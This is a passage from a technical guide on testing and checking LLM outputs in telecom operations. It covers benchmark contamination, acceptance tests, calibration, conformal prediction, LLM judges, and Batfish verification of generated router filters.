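In *Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering*, Caraus, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) measured variation directly by giving two open models, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 32B, the same 105 exercises 20 times each. The exercises came from a wireless communications textbook, and about 60% were conceptual and 40% mathematical. The models had to write their own answers rather than choose from options, and the textbook's official solution manual was the answer key.

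The researchers compared each answer with the key in three ways. They counted overlapping words and phrases, measured similarity of meaning with a small language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and had an LLM mark each answer from 0 to 10. Gemma did better than DeepSeek on all three. About 40% of Gemma's answers scored above 0.6 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 5% of DeepSeek's. The average similarity of meaning was 0.4 for Gemma and 0.3 for DeepSeek.

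The consistency results were more mixed. Across repeated runs, DeepSeek's wording varied less, but Gemma's meaning varied less. The marks for Gemma's answers were also steadier, with a standard deviation below one point out of ten for over 80% of the questions. Which model an operator would prefer on consistency therefore depends on whether it compares wording or meaning. Meaning matters more for engineering work, and ideally the test would extract and compare the recommended action or numerical value.

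The study is more useful as a template for repeated testing than as a measure of accuracy, because it doesn't report what share of the answers were right. Similarity is a poor substitute for accuracy, since "0.0155" and "0.155" look alike but differ by a factor of ten. Each model also graded its own answers, so some of Gemma's advantage on the third measure could come from more lenient grading. Consistency doesn't show that answers are correct, since a model can give the same wrong frequency 20 times.

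### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training text includes the test questions and their answers, such as a TeleQnA question about a 3GPP clause and the letter of the right option. The model can then reproduce the answer without being able to work out the answer to a similar question. Training on the 3GPP specifications themselves isn't contamination, because an engineer would want the model to learn them.

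Public benchmarks are especially likely to end up in training data, because anyone who collects text from the web may collect the test too. Wang, Wu and colleagues removed every training example whose question and answer exactly matched a test item after standardising the format. That filter wouldn't catch a reworded question or a calculation with one number changed, and it couldn't remove anything the Qwen model had learned before the telecom training began. TelecomGPT-R1 could therefore have memorised test items, although none of this shows that it did.

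As another check, Caraus and colleagues asked the models to name the source of their answers. DeepSeek never cited the textbook, and Gemma cited it occasionally but never mentioned the solution manual. The researchers concluded that neither model had seen the solutions. The models' responses are weak evidence for this, because an LLM has no record of where it learned something and generates a citation in the same way as any other text.

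An engineer can test the model better by rewording the questions, shuffling the answer options, or replacing the numbers and recalculating the answers. If the score drops sharply on changed questions of equal difficulty, the model was probably relying on memory or on the wording. The model is even less likely to have memorized answers about events that happened after its developers collected the training text.

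### Choosing an answer and writing one

Multiple choice makes the model's task easier in one respect, because the right answer is always among the options. With eight causes to choose from, random guessing scores 12.5% on average. An engineer who asks why a site is slow doesn't list possible causes, so the model has to come up with the cause itself.

The format can also mark a good diagnosis as wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues show a response in which the model calculated every measurement correctly and identified excessive antenna tilt, but gave the letter for a different cause. The benchmark would count this as a failure, even though an engineer would have received a correct explanation. Models also sometimes pick the right letter for a wrong reason, and the benchmark marks them correct.

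Written explanations can also make wrong answers convincing. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the smaller, 9-billion-parameter version of the model, describes how GPT-5.5 handled a case of slow downloads. The phone had changed cells just as the speed dropped, and GPT-5.5 attributed the slowdown to that change without checking the antenna's tilt, which was the real cause. This error loses one mark on TeleLogs, but in an operations centre the coincidence in timing might persuade a tired engineer to accept the wrong diagnosis.

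### What public benchmarks are good for

Public benchmarks still have advantages that private tests lack. Every supplier faces the same questions, so none can pick only those that suit its product. GSMA argues that open tests also let outsiders reproduce the results. The published scores for each test, along with a footnote, let readers see the effect of the easier TeleTables setting. Readers could not find a similar difference in a supplier's confidential evaluation.

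GSMA's test suite also saves operators work. It has 16,866 items, according to GSMA, which is more than most operators could write themselves. A free tool runs all of them inside the operator's own systems with one command, and there is a subset of 1,700 items for quick trials. GSMA also offers simulated networks, including a complete 5G network in software. In these, an agent has to configure equipment or find a fault, and testers can measure the effect. These tasks are closer to agents' real work than multiple-choice questions are.

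A low score is often more useful than a high one. A model that can't answer TeleQnA questions when given the options probably won't explain the same standards unaided, so the operator can drop it from the shortlist. A high score only justifies further testing. *OTel LLM 4B IT*, the model card for one of AT&T's OTel models, similarly warns that overall scores can hide differences between subjects and advises verifying the model's content before using it in network configuration.

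### Building the operator's own acceptance test

An acceptance test checks how the exact system an operator plans to use performs on the operator's own work. For an LLM that diagnoses faults, the natural test cases are held-out incidents, which are past faults the model hasn't seen. The operator should choose incidents that happened after the cut-off date of the model's training text. It should also remove them from the document store the system searches, because otherwise the system may retrieve the closed fault report and copy the answer.

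The input for each test case should contain only what was available when the diagnosis was due. If an alarm came in at 02:10 and an engineer found the cause at 04:00, the input should leave out the engineer's notes from 04:00. One storm may produce forty fault reports, and these should count as one incident so that the storm doesn't dominate the score. Many closed reports give a cause that nobody confirmed, so two engineers can review each case separately. Where they disagree, the right answer may be "not enough evidence". The test should include some of these cases so that a model that always names a cause loses marks.

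A random sample of incidents will be mostly routine. The operator can add rare and dangerous faults, such as a partial failure of emergency calling, but it should report the model's results on them separately, because including them in the average would make the score a poor estimate of everyday performance.

Next, engineers write several versions of each input. One might begin "Cell 4471-B out of service" and another "no calls through sector B at site 4471". Other versions can change the order of the alarms or add an irrelevant one. The model should give the same diagnosis for every version, but an engineer has to check that the rewording hasn't changed the facts. Engineers should also change one important fact, such as the state of a power supply, so that the right diagnosis changes. A model that keeps its old answer has probably relied on superficial features of the case.

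The system should then process each input several times, with the same settings as in live use. Suppose an operator runs each of 200 incidents five times. It should calculate the confidence interval from the 200 incidents rather than the 1,000 outputs, because the five answers about one incident tend to be right or wrong together and so are not independent tests. If a model gets 172 incidents right in all five runs, its score is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about five percentage points either way.

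Finally, engineers grade each error by what would have happened if someone had acted on it. They shouldn't know which model produced the output. An LLM can help to sort the obvious cases, provided that engineers check a sample of its marks, including some outputs that it passed. Here are invented results for two models:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs, of 1,000 | 930 | 900 |
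| Incidents right in all five runs, of 200 | 172 | 174 |
| Minor errors (wasted time) | 55 | 92 |
| Serious errors (a longer outage) | 12 | 8 |
| Critical errors (loss of emergency calls) | 3 | 0 |

Model A has the higher accuracy score, but most operators would probably choose Model B. Model B makes more mistakes, but most are harmless, and it tends to repeat them on the same incidents, so engineers can learn where to expect them. Two hundred incidents without a critical error are far too few to prove that such errors are rare enough for live use.

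The operator should set its pass marks before seeing any results, or it may be tempted to fit them to the model it already prefers. For instance, it could require no critical errors, no more than ten serious ones and a better result than its existing diagnostic software on the same incidents. Giving some of the cases to engineers under normal time pressure would show how the model compares with the people it is meant to help.

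A pass applies only to the version tested. The model card *OTel 2.0 LLM 31B IT* warns that the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may change every week, and it advises users to fix a particular version for evaluation and live use. Changing the prompt, the document store or the tools can alter the outputs just as much, so each of these changes also calls for a new test.

The test also becomes less reliable the more it is used. Engineers who see a failure will adjust the prompt until that case passes, and after a few rounds the score mostly measures how well they have fitted the system to those 200 incidents. One remedy is to hold back a second set of incidents until the final decision, and to add new ones as they happen.

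## Check written answers and fault diagnoses

An acceptance test can show that a model gets about 90% of diagnoses right, but not which later diagnoses will be wrong, so operators have to check each output as it arrives. Software can sometimes prove that a configuration has a required property, but no program can prove that a paragraph about a 3GPP specification is right or that a cell went down for the reason a model gives. Operators can compare these outputs with evidence, estimate how likely each one is to be right, or have a second model judge them.

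### Tracing an answer to its source

Checking against evidence begins with the retrieval step described earlier. Software usually turns the engineer's question and each passage of the specifications into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In an example from Ericsson's *Evaluating Generative AI for telecom*, a general-purpose model gave a relevant passage a similarity score of 0.72 and two irrelevant ones 0.57 and 0.60. A model adapted to telecoms separated them much more clearly, giving the relevant passage 0.62 and the irrelevant ones 0.21 and 0.22.

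A passage can be similar to an answer without supporting it. In *Tell me the truth*, Lipizzi (2024) scored invented statements about supply chains by their similarity to a reference text. "Suppliers provide materials" scored 0.65 against the sentence "supply chain includes sourcing", and "Suppliers provide money" scored 0.64.

A claim check is stricter. A person or an LLM splits the answer into statements that can each be true or false, then tests whether each one follows from the cited passage, contradicts it or goes beyond it.

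### A real clause from the wrong release

When a phone loses its radio connection, the base station can restore it with a message called RRCReestablishment, which 3GPP defines in specification TS 38.331. Suppose an operator's base stations follow Release 16 of the 3GPP specifications, and an engineer asks a language model whether this message can carry settings for a phone that reaches the network through another phone nearby. The model answers that the message can carry the settings in an optional field and can leave out a counter that helps renew the security keys, and it cites the message's definition.

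| Claim in the answer | Release 17 definition | Release 16 definition |
|---|---|---|
| The message has a field for these settings | Supports the claim | Has no such field |
| The field is optional | Supports the claim | Has no such field |
| The message can leave out the counter | Contradicts the claim | Contradicts the claim |

The two definitions appear in *VUPER* (2026), a paper on software that reads such messages. Release 16 leaves an empty space for later additions, and Release 17 puts the new field there. If the search returns the Release 17 text, a claim check will catch the mistake about the counter but pass the other two claims, because the clause exists and the claims follow from it. Those two claims are still wrong for this operator. An engineer who believed them might spend a night investigating why a Release 16 base station isn't sending a field that Release 16 doesn't include.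 *VUPER* lists six more message parts whose structure changed between these two releases.

The remedy is to label every passage with its release and check that the label matches the equipment's release. *TelcoAI* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM extracts any release and specification numbers from the question, and software then discards passages with other labels. If an engineer asks about "our base stations" without naming a release, the operator's software should add it from the equipment inventory. Ordinary code can also look up each field name in the definitions for that release.

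Even the release number may not be enough to identify the exact text of a clause. 3GPP members propose changes through formal change requests. *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (2025) sorts these into corrections, new features, changes to existing features, edits to wording, and updates that match a change in an earlier release. Approved requests go into newer versions, so a correction can alter a clause while the release number stays the same. *DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) stores each clause with its version number and records the lines that changed between versions. It uses this record to explain how a feature evolved, but a checker could also use it to see whether a cited clause has changed. An answer that cites the wrong version needs a new check only if the clause is different in the right one.

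### What a claim check misses

A claim check tests what an answer includes, so it can pass an answer that leaves out an important condition. In 3GPP specifications, the condition is often in another document. For example, TS 38.211 may define a radio feature whose operating conditions are in TS 38.214. Manvattira and colleagues tested retrieval on cross-references that experts had confirmed as helpful. Similarity search found 23% of them, while their own system, which detects clause numbers in the text and looks up those clauses, found 71%. Only 19% of the references their system returned were helpful, so the model still had to pick out the relevant ones.

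Ghosh and colleagues measured their system's omissions and unsupported claims separately. Its answers to 41 questions prepared by experts contained 87% of the facts in the experts' own answers. On questions that drew on several documents, the retrieved text supported 92% of the system's claims. Llama 3.3 70B split the answers into claims and checked them, so any mistakes it made affect both figures. The whole process took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 7 for a model without retrieval.

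A model can also misread the right text. *CellularS2-Bench* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about Release 17 specifications, using software that retrieved clauses, tables and figures. GPT-5.6 Terra had the correct evidence for every question that combined several clauses, but only 71% of its answers were fully correct. It also had the correct evidence for every question about tables and figures, but got only 64% right. Claude Sonnet 5 had the correct evidence for every question of both kinds and got about 90% right. An operator that checks only whether a citation points to the relevant clause would miss these errors.

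Instructing the model to give no answer when it lacks support may prevent some errors. *Semantics Over Syntax* (2026), a study of security flaws in phone modems, used an LLM to extract rules from 3GPP text. The model received only selected passages and had to return "NO_RULE" if they didn't support a rule. Each rule had to cite its source, and fixed code then checked the citation and the rule's scope. Ordinary software handled numerical limits, and the LLM handled only relations between fields. The model found far fewer rules without the explanatory text from other documents. An operator that gives its model too little text would likewise get fewer useful answers, even if the approach remained safe.

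### Checking a diagnosis against the network

The evidence for checking a fault diagnosis comes from the network itself. Suppose twelve cells go down and an LLM blames a cut in the fibre to router R2. A program can work out what else would be true if the fibre were cut and compare that with the network's records.

The topology, the map of what connects to what, shows which cells depend on that fibre. If two of the twelve reach the core network by another route, the cut can't explain why they failed. If a thirteenth cell connects only through that fibre but still carries calls, the diagnosis is wrong or the map is out of date.

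Alarm times help check a diagnosis because a cause must come before its effects. If the first cell raised its alarm at 02:13 and the fibre link raised one at 02:14, the fibre cut seems to have come too late to cause the cell's alarm. That holds only if the clocks agree and both devices report faults immediately. If the management system stamps alarms when it collects them, every five minutes, the timestamps don't show which alarm came first within those five minutes.

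Measurements can test the cause more directly. A cut fibre carries no light to R2, so the optical power R2 receives should drop to almost zero. If it stayed normal all night, the fibre is intact. The program should also confirm that every alarm and reading in the LLM's answer appears in the records, since an LLM can fabricate plausible alarms as well as commands.

These checks are better at rejecting a diagnosis than at confirming one. A power failure at the far end of the fibre would take down the same cells in the same order as a fibre fault, and would also cut off the light. An engineer can tell the two apart only with a measurement that differs between them, such as whether the equipment at the far end still responds over a backup link. In the slow-download case described earlier, checking the antenna's tilt would have exposed GPT-5.5's mistake, but checking the timing alone would not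 have.

A failed check doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong either. If a technician moved a cable last month and nobody updated the inventory, the program may reject a correct diagnosis. It makes sense for the program to show the engineer the conflicting record and leave the decision to them.

### Confidence and calibration

When evidence is missing or inconclusive, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right would help. The model can give this estimate when prompted, or software can calculate it from the token probabilities. Consistency across repeated runs is another, weaker signal.

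A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record. Of all the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. An analyst sorts the outputs into groups with similar confidence and calculates:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵍ / *n*) × |*acc*ᵍ − *conf*ᵍ|

Here *n*ᵍ is the number of outputs in group *g*, *n* is the total number of outputs, *acc*ᵍ is the share of the group that is right, and *conf*ᵍ is the group's average confidence. Σ means the sum over all groups. Suppose a model gives 60 diagnoses with 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 65% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

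An engineer can use a model's confidence to choose which diagnoses to check only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 85% of the time and always reports 85% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong diagnoses.

### Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling

*Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling* (Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve on the usual method of estimating confidence, in which a model answers a question and rates its confidence from 1 to 5 in the same run. With that method, a small model rated nearly all its answers 4 or 5, whether they were right or wrong. The researchers attribute this to the model justifying its answer while still writing it.

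The method separates answering a question from rating confidence in the answer. In the first pass, the model writes an answer and its reasoning (chain of thought). In the second, the same model receives the question, answer and reasoning, but not the correct answer. It lists one or two technical assumptions, checks whether they lead to the answer and gives a rating from 1 to 5. It repeats this rating several times independently, and the average is the final confidence score. The method needs no extra training.

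The researchers tested three sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 model, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from GSMA's test suite. The 12B model answered the full set of 13,002 questions, and the other two answered a subset of 1,300. The table's fourth column shows the ECE of a hypothetical model that has the same accuracy but always reports 100% confidence, which equals the share of wrong answers.

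| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE if always certain | ECE, usual method | ECE, Twin-Pass | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | 4B | 68.5% | 0.315 | 0.400 | 0.108 | 73% |
| TeleQnA | 12B | 68.5% | 0.315 | 0.314 | 0.244 | 22% |
| TeleQnA | 27B | 74.3% | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.172 | 33% |
| ORANBench | 4B | 69.3% | 0.307 | 0.800 | 0.093 | 88% |
| ORANBench | 12B | 67.7% | 0.323 | 0.318 | 0.249 | 22% |
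| ORANBench | 27B | 74.7% | 0.253 | 0.252 | 0.208 | 17% |
| srsRANBench | 4B | 85.3% | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.108 | 27% |
| srsRANBench | 12B | 80.4% | 0.196 | 0.191 | 0.107 | 44% |
| srsRANBench | 27B | 75.3% | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.168 | 31% |

The paper reports reductions in ECE of up to 88%, but that maximum depends on the 0.800 for the 4B model on ORANBench, which is hard to believe. If nearly all ratings were 4 or 5 and 69% of the answers were right, no ordinary conversion of ratings into probabilities would give an ECE close to 0.800. The 0.400 on TeleQnA also looks too high. The other seven figures for the usual method almost match the fourth column, as they should when a model's confidence ratings are nearly always at or near the maximum. The reductions from those seven figures, which range from 17% to 44%, are probably a better guide to what the paper's method achieves.

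Saenko and colleagues also suggest that answers with an average score of 4.5 or more skip human review, and that those below 3 go to an engineer or be discarded. In the top group, which the paper labels "Auto-Accept", the 12B model was right 73% of the time and the 27B model 78%, so more than a fifth of these answers were wrong. The models' accuracy over all questions works out at about 70% and 74%, so a high score adds only three or four percentage points. The 4B model never gave its own answers an average as high as 4.5. When it rated the 12B model's answers, about 73% of those in its top group were right.

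One example in the paper shows why the critiques should be read with caution. Asked what CSAT stands for, a model invented "Coexistence Support for Access Technologies" and rated its confidence at 5. The second pass correctly cut the score to 1.66, but the critique also included the false claim that CSAT means customer satisfaction and that no cellular technology has this abbreviation. In cellular networks, CSAT stands for carrier sense adaptive transmission, which lets mobile networks share radio channels with Wi-Fi.

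The paper doesn't report the amount of computation or the number of ratings per answer. With three ratings, each question would take four runs of the model instead of the usual one, or 52,008 runs for the full set. The model also has to process the earlier reasoning for each rating. The ratings can run at the same time, so the delay need not grow as fast as the amount of computation.

### Choosing a threshold

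A confidence score becomes a check when the operator sets a threshold. The system accepts outputs above it and sends the rest to engineers. Suppose a model produces 1,000 diagnoses, of which 850 are right and 150 wrong. These invented figures show three possible thresholds:

| Diagnoses accepted | Accuracy of those accepted | Errors accepted | Cases sent to engineers | Errors among those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
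| 1,000 | 85% | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 | 96% | 28 | 300 | 122 |
| 400 | 99% | 4 | 600 | 146 |

Accepting the 700 most confident diagnoses lets 28 errors through. Engineers receive the other 300, of which 122 are wrong, so they examine about two and a half cases for each error. Lowering the number accepted from 700 to 400 gives them another 300 cases containing only 24 errors, or more than twelve cases per error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an accepted error does and whether the engineers have time. The calculation also optimistically assumes that they recognise every error they see.

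As with the acceptance test, the operator should measure the result on incidents it didn't use to choose the threshold. Even then, 28 errors per 700 accepted is only an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 38 errors.

Any of the 28 could involve a failure of emergency calling, so a simple rule could be to send every diagnosis that involves emergency services to an engineer, whatever the model's confidence.

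### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold usually comes with no guarantee about future cases. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, provides a guarantee by listing enough possible causes to include the true cause at a chosen rate.

The operator starts with past faults whose causes are known and that were not used to train the model. For each fault, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true cause. It then sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of faults and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 199 faults and a miss rate of 5%, that is the 190th score.

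Suppose the 190th result is 0.93. For each new fault, the system lists every cause to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.07. If the model gives 0.62 to an antenna fault, 0.25 to a power failure, 0.08 to a cut fibre and less than 0.07 to everything else, the engineer gets a list of those three causes. Over many such faults, the list will include the true cause at least 95% of the time on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a worse model produces longer lists.

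The guarantee applies to all faults taken together, so the list could include the true cause for 99% of common faults but only half of rare ones. It also does not mean that 95% of single-cause lists are right, and those are the lists an operator would most like to accept without review. The method needs a set of causes to choose from. If an LLM writes free text, an extra step is needed to sort its diagnoses into categories, and that step can introduce errors.

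The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the past faults and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails when the network changes. If the operator upgrades its base stations in March, a familiar alarm may have a new cause in April, and the guarantee no longer holds for a threshold set from January's faults. The assumption also fails when a storm produces forty related faults, even if no equipment changes.

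Operators can recalculate the threshold from recent faults or give those faults more weight. Some methods lengthen the lists after each miss and shorten them after successes. This can keep the long-run miss rate near the target even as conditions change, but it doesn't guarantee that rate on the first night after an upgrade. These methods also depend on operators learning the true cause soon after each fault, which often doesn't happen.

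### A second model as judge

A second LLM can also mark each output, as in GSMA's TeleYAML test. This judge typically receives the question, the answer, a reference answer and marking instructions, and returns a mark with a short explanation. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes judges that rate the answers of telecom customer-service chatbots, and warns that a biased judge could lead to misguided decisions. Ericsson notes that judge models "also hallucinate".

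Judges can do well when the right answer is short and known. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers to general factual questions. Manvattira and colleagues had a judge choose between pairs of answers about 5G, then asked telecom experts to re-examine 144 of its choices. The experts agreed with 92.4% of these choices, and most disagreements involved answers of similar quality. Because judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders.

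In both tests, someone already knew the right answer. An operator checking a new diagnosis has no reference answer to give the judge. The operator can supply the retrieved clauses or network measurements instead, but then the judge has to interpret them, as the first model did. The published agreement rates therefore probably overstate how well judges perform in live use.

Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis*, compared GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges. Three smaller models wrote short answers to 100 questions on each of three subjects, and each judge marked every answer right or wrong. The judges had a reference answer but were told to rely mainly on their own knowledge of telecoms. Average agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 90% to 98% across the nine sets of answers.

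The exception behind the lowest figure is the set of fault diagnoses by Claude Haiku 4.5. The two Gemini judges agreed with each other on 98% of them, but GPT-5.5 agreed with each Gemini judge on only 86%. GPT-5.5 passed 82 of the 100 diagnoses, while the Gemini judges each passed about 94. These figures imply that each Gemini judge failed only about five of the 18 diagnoses that GPT-5.5 failed. A majority vote among the three would have matched the two Gemini judges almost every time.

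Raw agreement looks high here partly because all three judges passed most of the answers. Two judges that pass 82% and 94% at random would agree about 78% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the judges achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.86 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.36, for GPT-5.5 and a Gemini judge, and about 0.82 for the two Gemini judges. No human expert marked the diagnoses, so we can't tell from the study whether GPT-5.5 was too strict or the Gemini judges too lenient. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that they measured consistency between judges rather than correctness.

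They attribute the closeness of the Gemini judges to training by the same company. Models from different companies may share errors too, because they learn from much of the same public text. If a popular web page misstates a 3GPP timer, both models may repeat the mistake. A model and its judge can also fail together when they receive the same faulty input. If the search returns a Release 17 clause for a Release 16 network, both will see text that supports the wrong answer. A judge that runs its own search, limited to the release listed in the inventory, would be more independent than one that only comes from a different company.

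The risk of shared errors is greatest when a model marks its own work. Xie and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judge its own answers and those of three other models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. On questions that combined several clauses, DeepSeek scored 95% and GPT-5.6 Terra 71%. The researchers hid the names of the systems, but a judge may still favour answers that resemble its own. Because the two judges marked different answers, we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the marking. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on retrieval for telecom questions, used LLM judges at four points in preparing its data and evaluating the results. If one model does both jobs, its blind spots can affect the test itself as well as the scores.

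An operator can test a judge on outputs that engineers have already marked, including wrong diagnoses from the acceptance test and correct ones with a single fact changed. It should submit each output several times because a judge may mark identical answers differently, as Caraus and colleagues recognised in their test design. The most important figure is the share of wrong outputs that the judge passes. In the example of 1,000 diagnoses with 150 errors, a judge that agreed with engineers 92% of the time would disagree with them on 80. If all 80 were wrong diagnoses that the judge passed, it would have missed more than half of the errors.

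## Check generated configurations and code with formal tools

Network equipment interprets a configuration by fixed rules, so software can apply the same rules in advance and prove some properties of the configuration's behavior. The proof covers only the properties someone has stated, and it depends on how accurately the software models the equipment.

### Four checks in order

A syntax check takes the least effort and comes first, because other tools can't analyse a file they can't read. A parser for the vendor's configuration language finds misspelt commands, missing brackets and lines in the wrong block. A live router does much the same when it accepts or rejects a command. But *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark in which LLM agents configure networks and see the results, notes that an accepted command doesn't guarantee correct network behaviour.

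A schema check compares a configuration with a list of the settings a device accepts and the type and range of values allowed for each. It would reject 5000 as the number of a virtual LAN (a separate network on shared cables), because the highest usable number is 4094. But it would accept the wrong slice code in the TeleYAML example, 1 instead of 2, because both codes are valid.

Legal values can still contradict one another. A router may apply a route map that nobody has defined, or two routers may claim the same address. Batfish's *Routing Protocol Sessions and Policies* describes a check that compares the settings at both ends of a connection between routers. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) recommends such local checks because they identify the faulty line directly. If a missing route map sends packets the wrong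 way, an engineer will find the error much faster from a list of undefined names than by tracing a lost packet.

The third check is of device-level policy, which covers what one device does with the routes and packets it receives. Batfish can show which line of an ACL matches a given packet and can prove statements about whole sets of packets.

The last step is to check how the whole network behaves. For example, router A may send packets for an address to router B, while B sends them back to A. Each setting looks reasonable on its own, but the packets go back and forth until they expire.

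### How Batfish models a network

Batfish starts from a snapshot, which contains the configuration files and can record which devices and links are up. The snapshot can describe a planned network as well as the current one, so an engineer can analyse a change before any router receives it.

Batfish first parses each vendor's files into a common format, so a line that sets a link's cost to 500 is represented the same way whichever company made the router. It then simulates how the routers exchange routes. Each simulated router announces the routes it knows, applies its route maps to the ones it receives, and keeps the best. This repeats until no router changes its choice. The result is a forwarding table for every router, which lists the outgoing link for each range of addresses.

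Next, Batfish follows packets through these tables in sets rather than one at a time. Brown and colleagues give the example of a router that sends packets for the range 10.0.3.0/24 over a link whose ACL allows only remote logins. Batfish might start with the set of all packets that use TCP, the protocol behind both web pages and remote logins. The forwarding table narrows the set to packets addressed to that range, and the ACL narrows it to remote logins. The final set contains no web traffic, so the configuration would fail a requirement to let web traffic through.

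Batfish then returns a counterexample, in this case a specific web packet, with the table entries and ACL lines it matched. It also shows a similar packet that does get through. If the two differ only in their port number, the engineer knows to look for a rule about ports.

A packet header has far too many possible values to test individually. Batfish stores a set of packets as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits in the header. It stores identical branches only once, which usually keeps the chart small. Brown and colleagues used Batfish on a laptop to analyse a data-centre network of 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes and answer 100 questions about reachability, all in about five minutes.

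Formal tools were finding real errors in network configurations long before LLMs wrote them. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the original paper on Batfish, reports many violations in two large university networks, and the operators confirmed most of them as configuration errors. Brown and colleagues describe an engineer who thought a new connection to an internet provider required changes to two devices, but found after several rounds of analysis with Batfish that it required changes to ten.

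### A filter that stops one route and misses 510

Suppose an operator must stop the route to 203.0.113.0/24, and any route to part of that range, from reaching a peer, a neighbouring network with which it exchanges traffic. The range covers the 256 addresses that share the same first 24 bits. The first half of it is 203.0.113.0/25. An LLM writes this filter for a Cisco router:

```
ip prefix-list TO-PEER deny 203.0.113.0/24
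ip prefix-list TO-PEER permit 0.0.0.0/0 le 32
```

The first line gives no range of prefix lengths, so the router applies it only to the exact /24. The second line permits routes of every prefix length up to 32 bits.

The filter passes the syntax and schema checks. If an engineer tests it with the /24, the router correctly rejects the route. A verifier can check whether the filter permits any route inside 203.0.113.0/24 with a length from 24 to 32. It computes the set of permitted routes, which is everything except the exact /24, and looks for overlap with the forbidden set. The forbidden set has 511 members (one /24, two /25s, four /26s and so on up to 256 /32s), and the filter permits 510 of them. The verifier returns one of these, such as 203.0.113.0/25, as a counterexample.

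The leak matters because routers use the most specific route that matches an address. A peer that learned the /25 would send traffic for those 128 addresses over this link, even if it had a route to the whole /24 elsewhere. Adding "le 32" to the first line prevents the leak. *Make Route Leaks History* (Parikh, 2020) uses the same form to block a range of private addresses.

A short script could test all 511 routes in this case. But most routing policies also depend on a route's labels and the networks it has passed through, which makes far too many combinations to test individually.

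Batfish's *Analyzing BGP Route Policies* describes a similar mistake. Two routers were supposed to reject all routes to private addresses, and both rejected the one tested. A search of all such routes found that the second router accepted 192.168.0.0/32 because its prefix list omitted the range of prefix lengths.

The requirement in the filter example is incomplete, because a filter that refuses every route would also satisfy it. The engineer also needs to check whether the filter refuses any route outside 203.0.113.0/24. This check is especially important when an LLM writes the repair, because refusing every route is an easy way to remove the first counterexample.

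Comparing the old and new policies can catch changes that nobody thought to forbid. Parikh's procedure collects the routes a peer is currently sending, runs them through both policies in Batfish and lists the differences. It covers only the routes that exist on the day of the test, so it supplements the search but can't replace it.

### Generate, verify and repair

A program can also send the counterexample back to the LLM that wrote the filter. The program runs the four checks in order, stops at the first failure, and describes the failure in a sentence such as "The filter permits 203.0.113.0/25, which it should refuse." The LLM writes a new version, and the program starts again from the syntax check. The loop ends when the configuration passes every check. If it still fails after a set number of attempts, an engineer takes over.

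The idea dates from 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, when Mondal, Tang and colleagues published *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* They found that GPT-4 alone wrote promising drafts with serious errors. They combined it with Batfish and with Campion, which compares the behaviour of two router configurations. In one experiment, GPT-4 translated a Cisco configuration into Juniper's language. In another, it configured seven routers so that internet providers couldn't reach one another through the network.

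The researchers measured "leverage", the number of automatic prompts for each prompt from a person. The translation took about 20 automatic prompts and two human ones, a leverage of 10. The experiment with seven routers took 12 automatic prompts and two human ones, a leverage of 6. Both experiments produced configurations that passed the verifiers. The figures come from one configuration and one small network, and the researchers pasted the "automatic" prompts into ChatGPT by hand because they had no API access to GPT-4. Leverage also rises when a model makes more mistakes that it can correct, so a high figure isn't necessarily good.

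GPT-4 couldn't repair some errors. It often dropped the range of lengths from a list of addresses, as in the filter example. In the second experiment, it wrote a rule that refused a route only if the route had all four listed labels, when any one should have been enough. Batfish produced a counterexample with one label, but GPT-4 couldn't correct the rule until a person told it to put each label in a separate rule. It also sometimes brought back an earlier error while fixing another, so the loop has to repeat every check after each attempt.

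Feedback about a single router worked better than feedback about the whole network. GPT-4 alternated between wrong strategies when the researchers gave it only the overall goal and a packet that violated that goal. They had more success when they gave each router its own small requirement and named the route map at fault. Clarify, the system described earlier that asks engineers to choose between behaviours, uses the same kind of loop to write a single rule.

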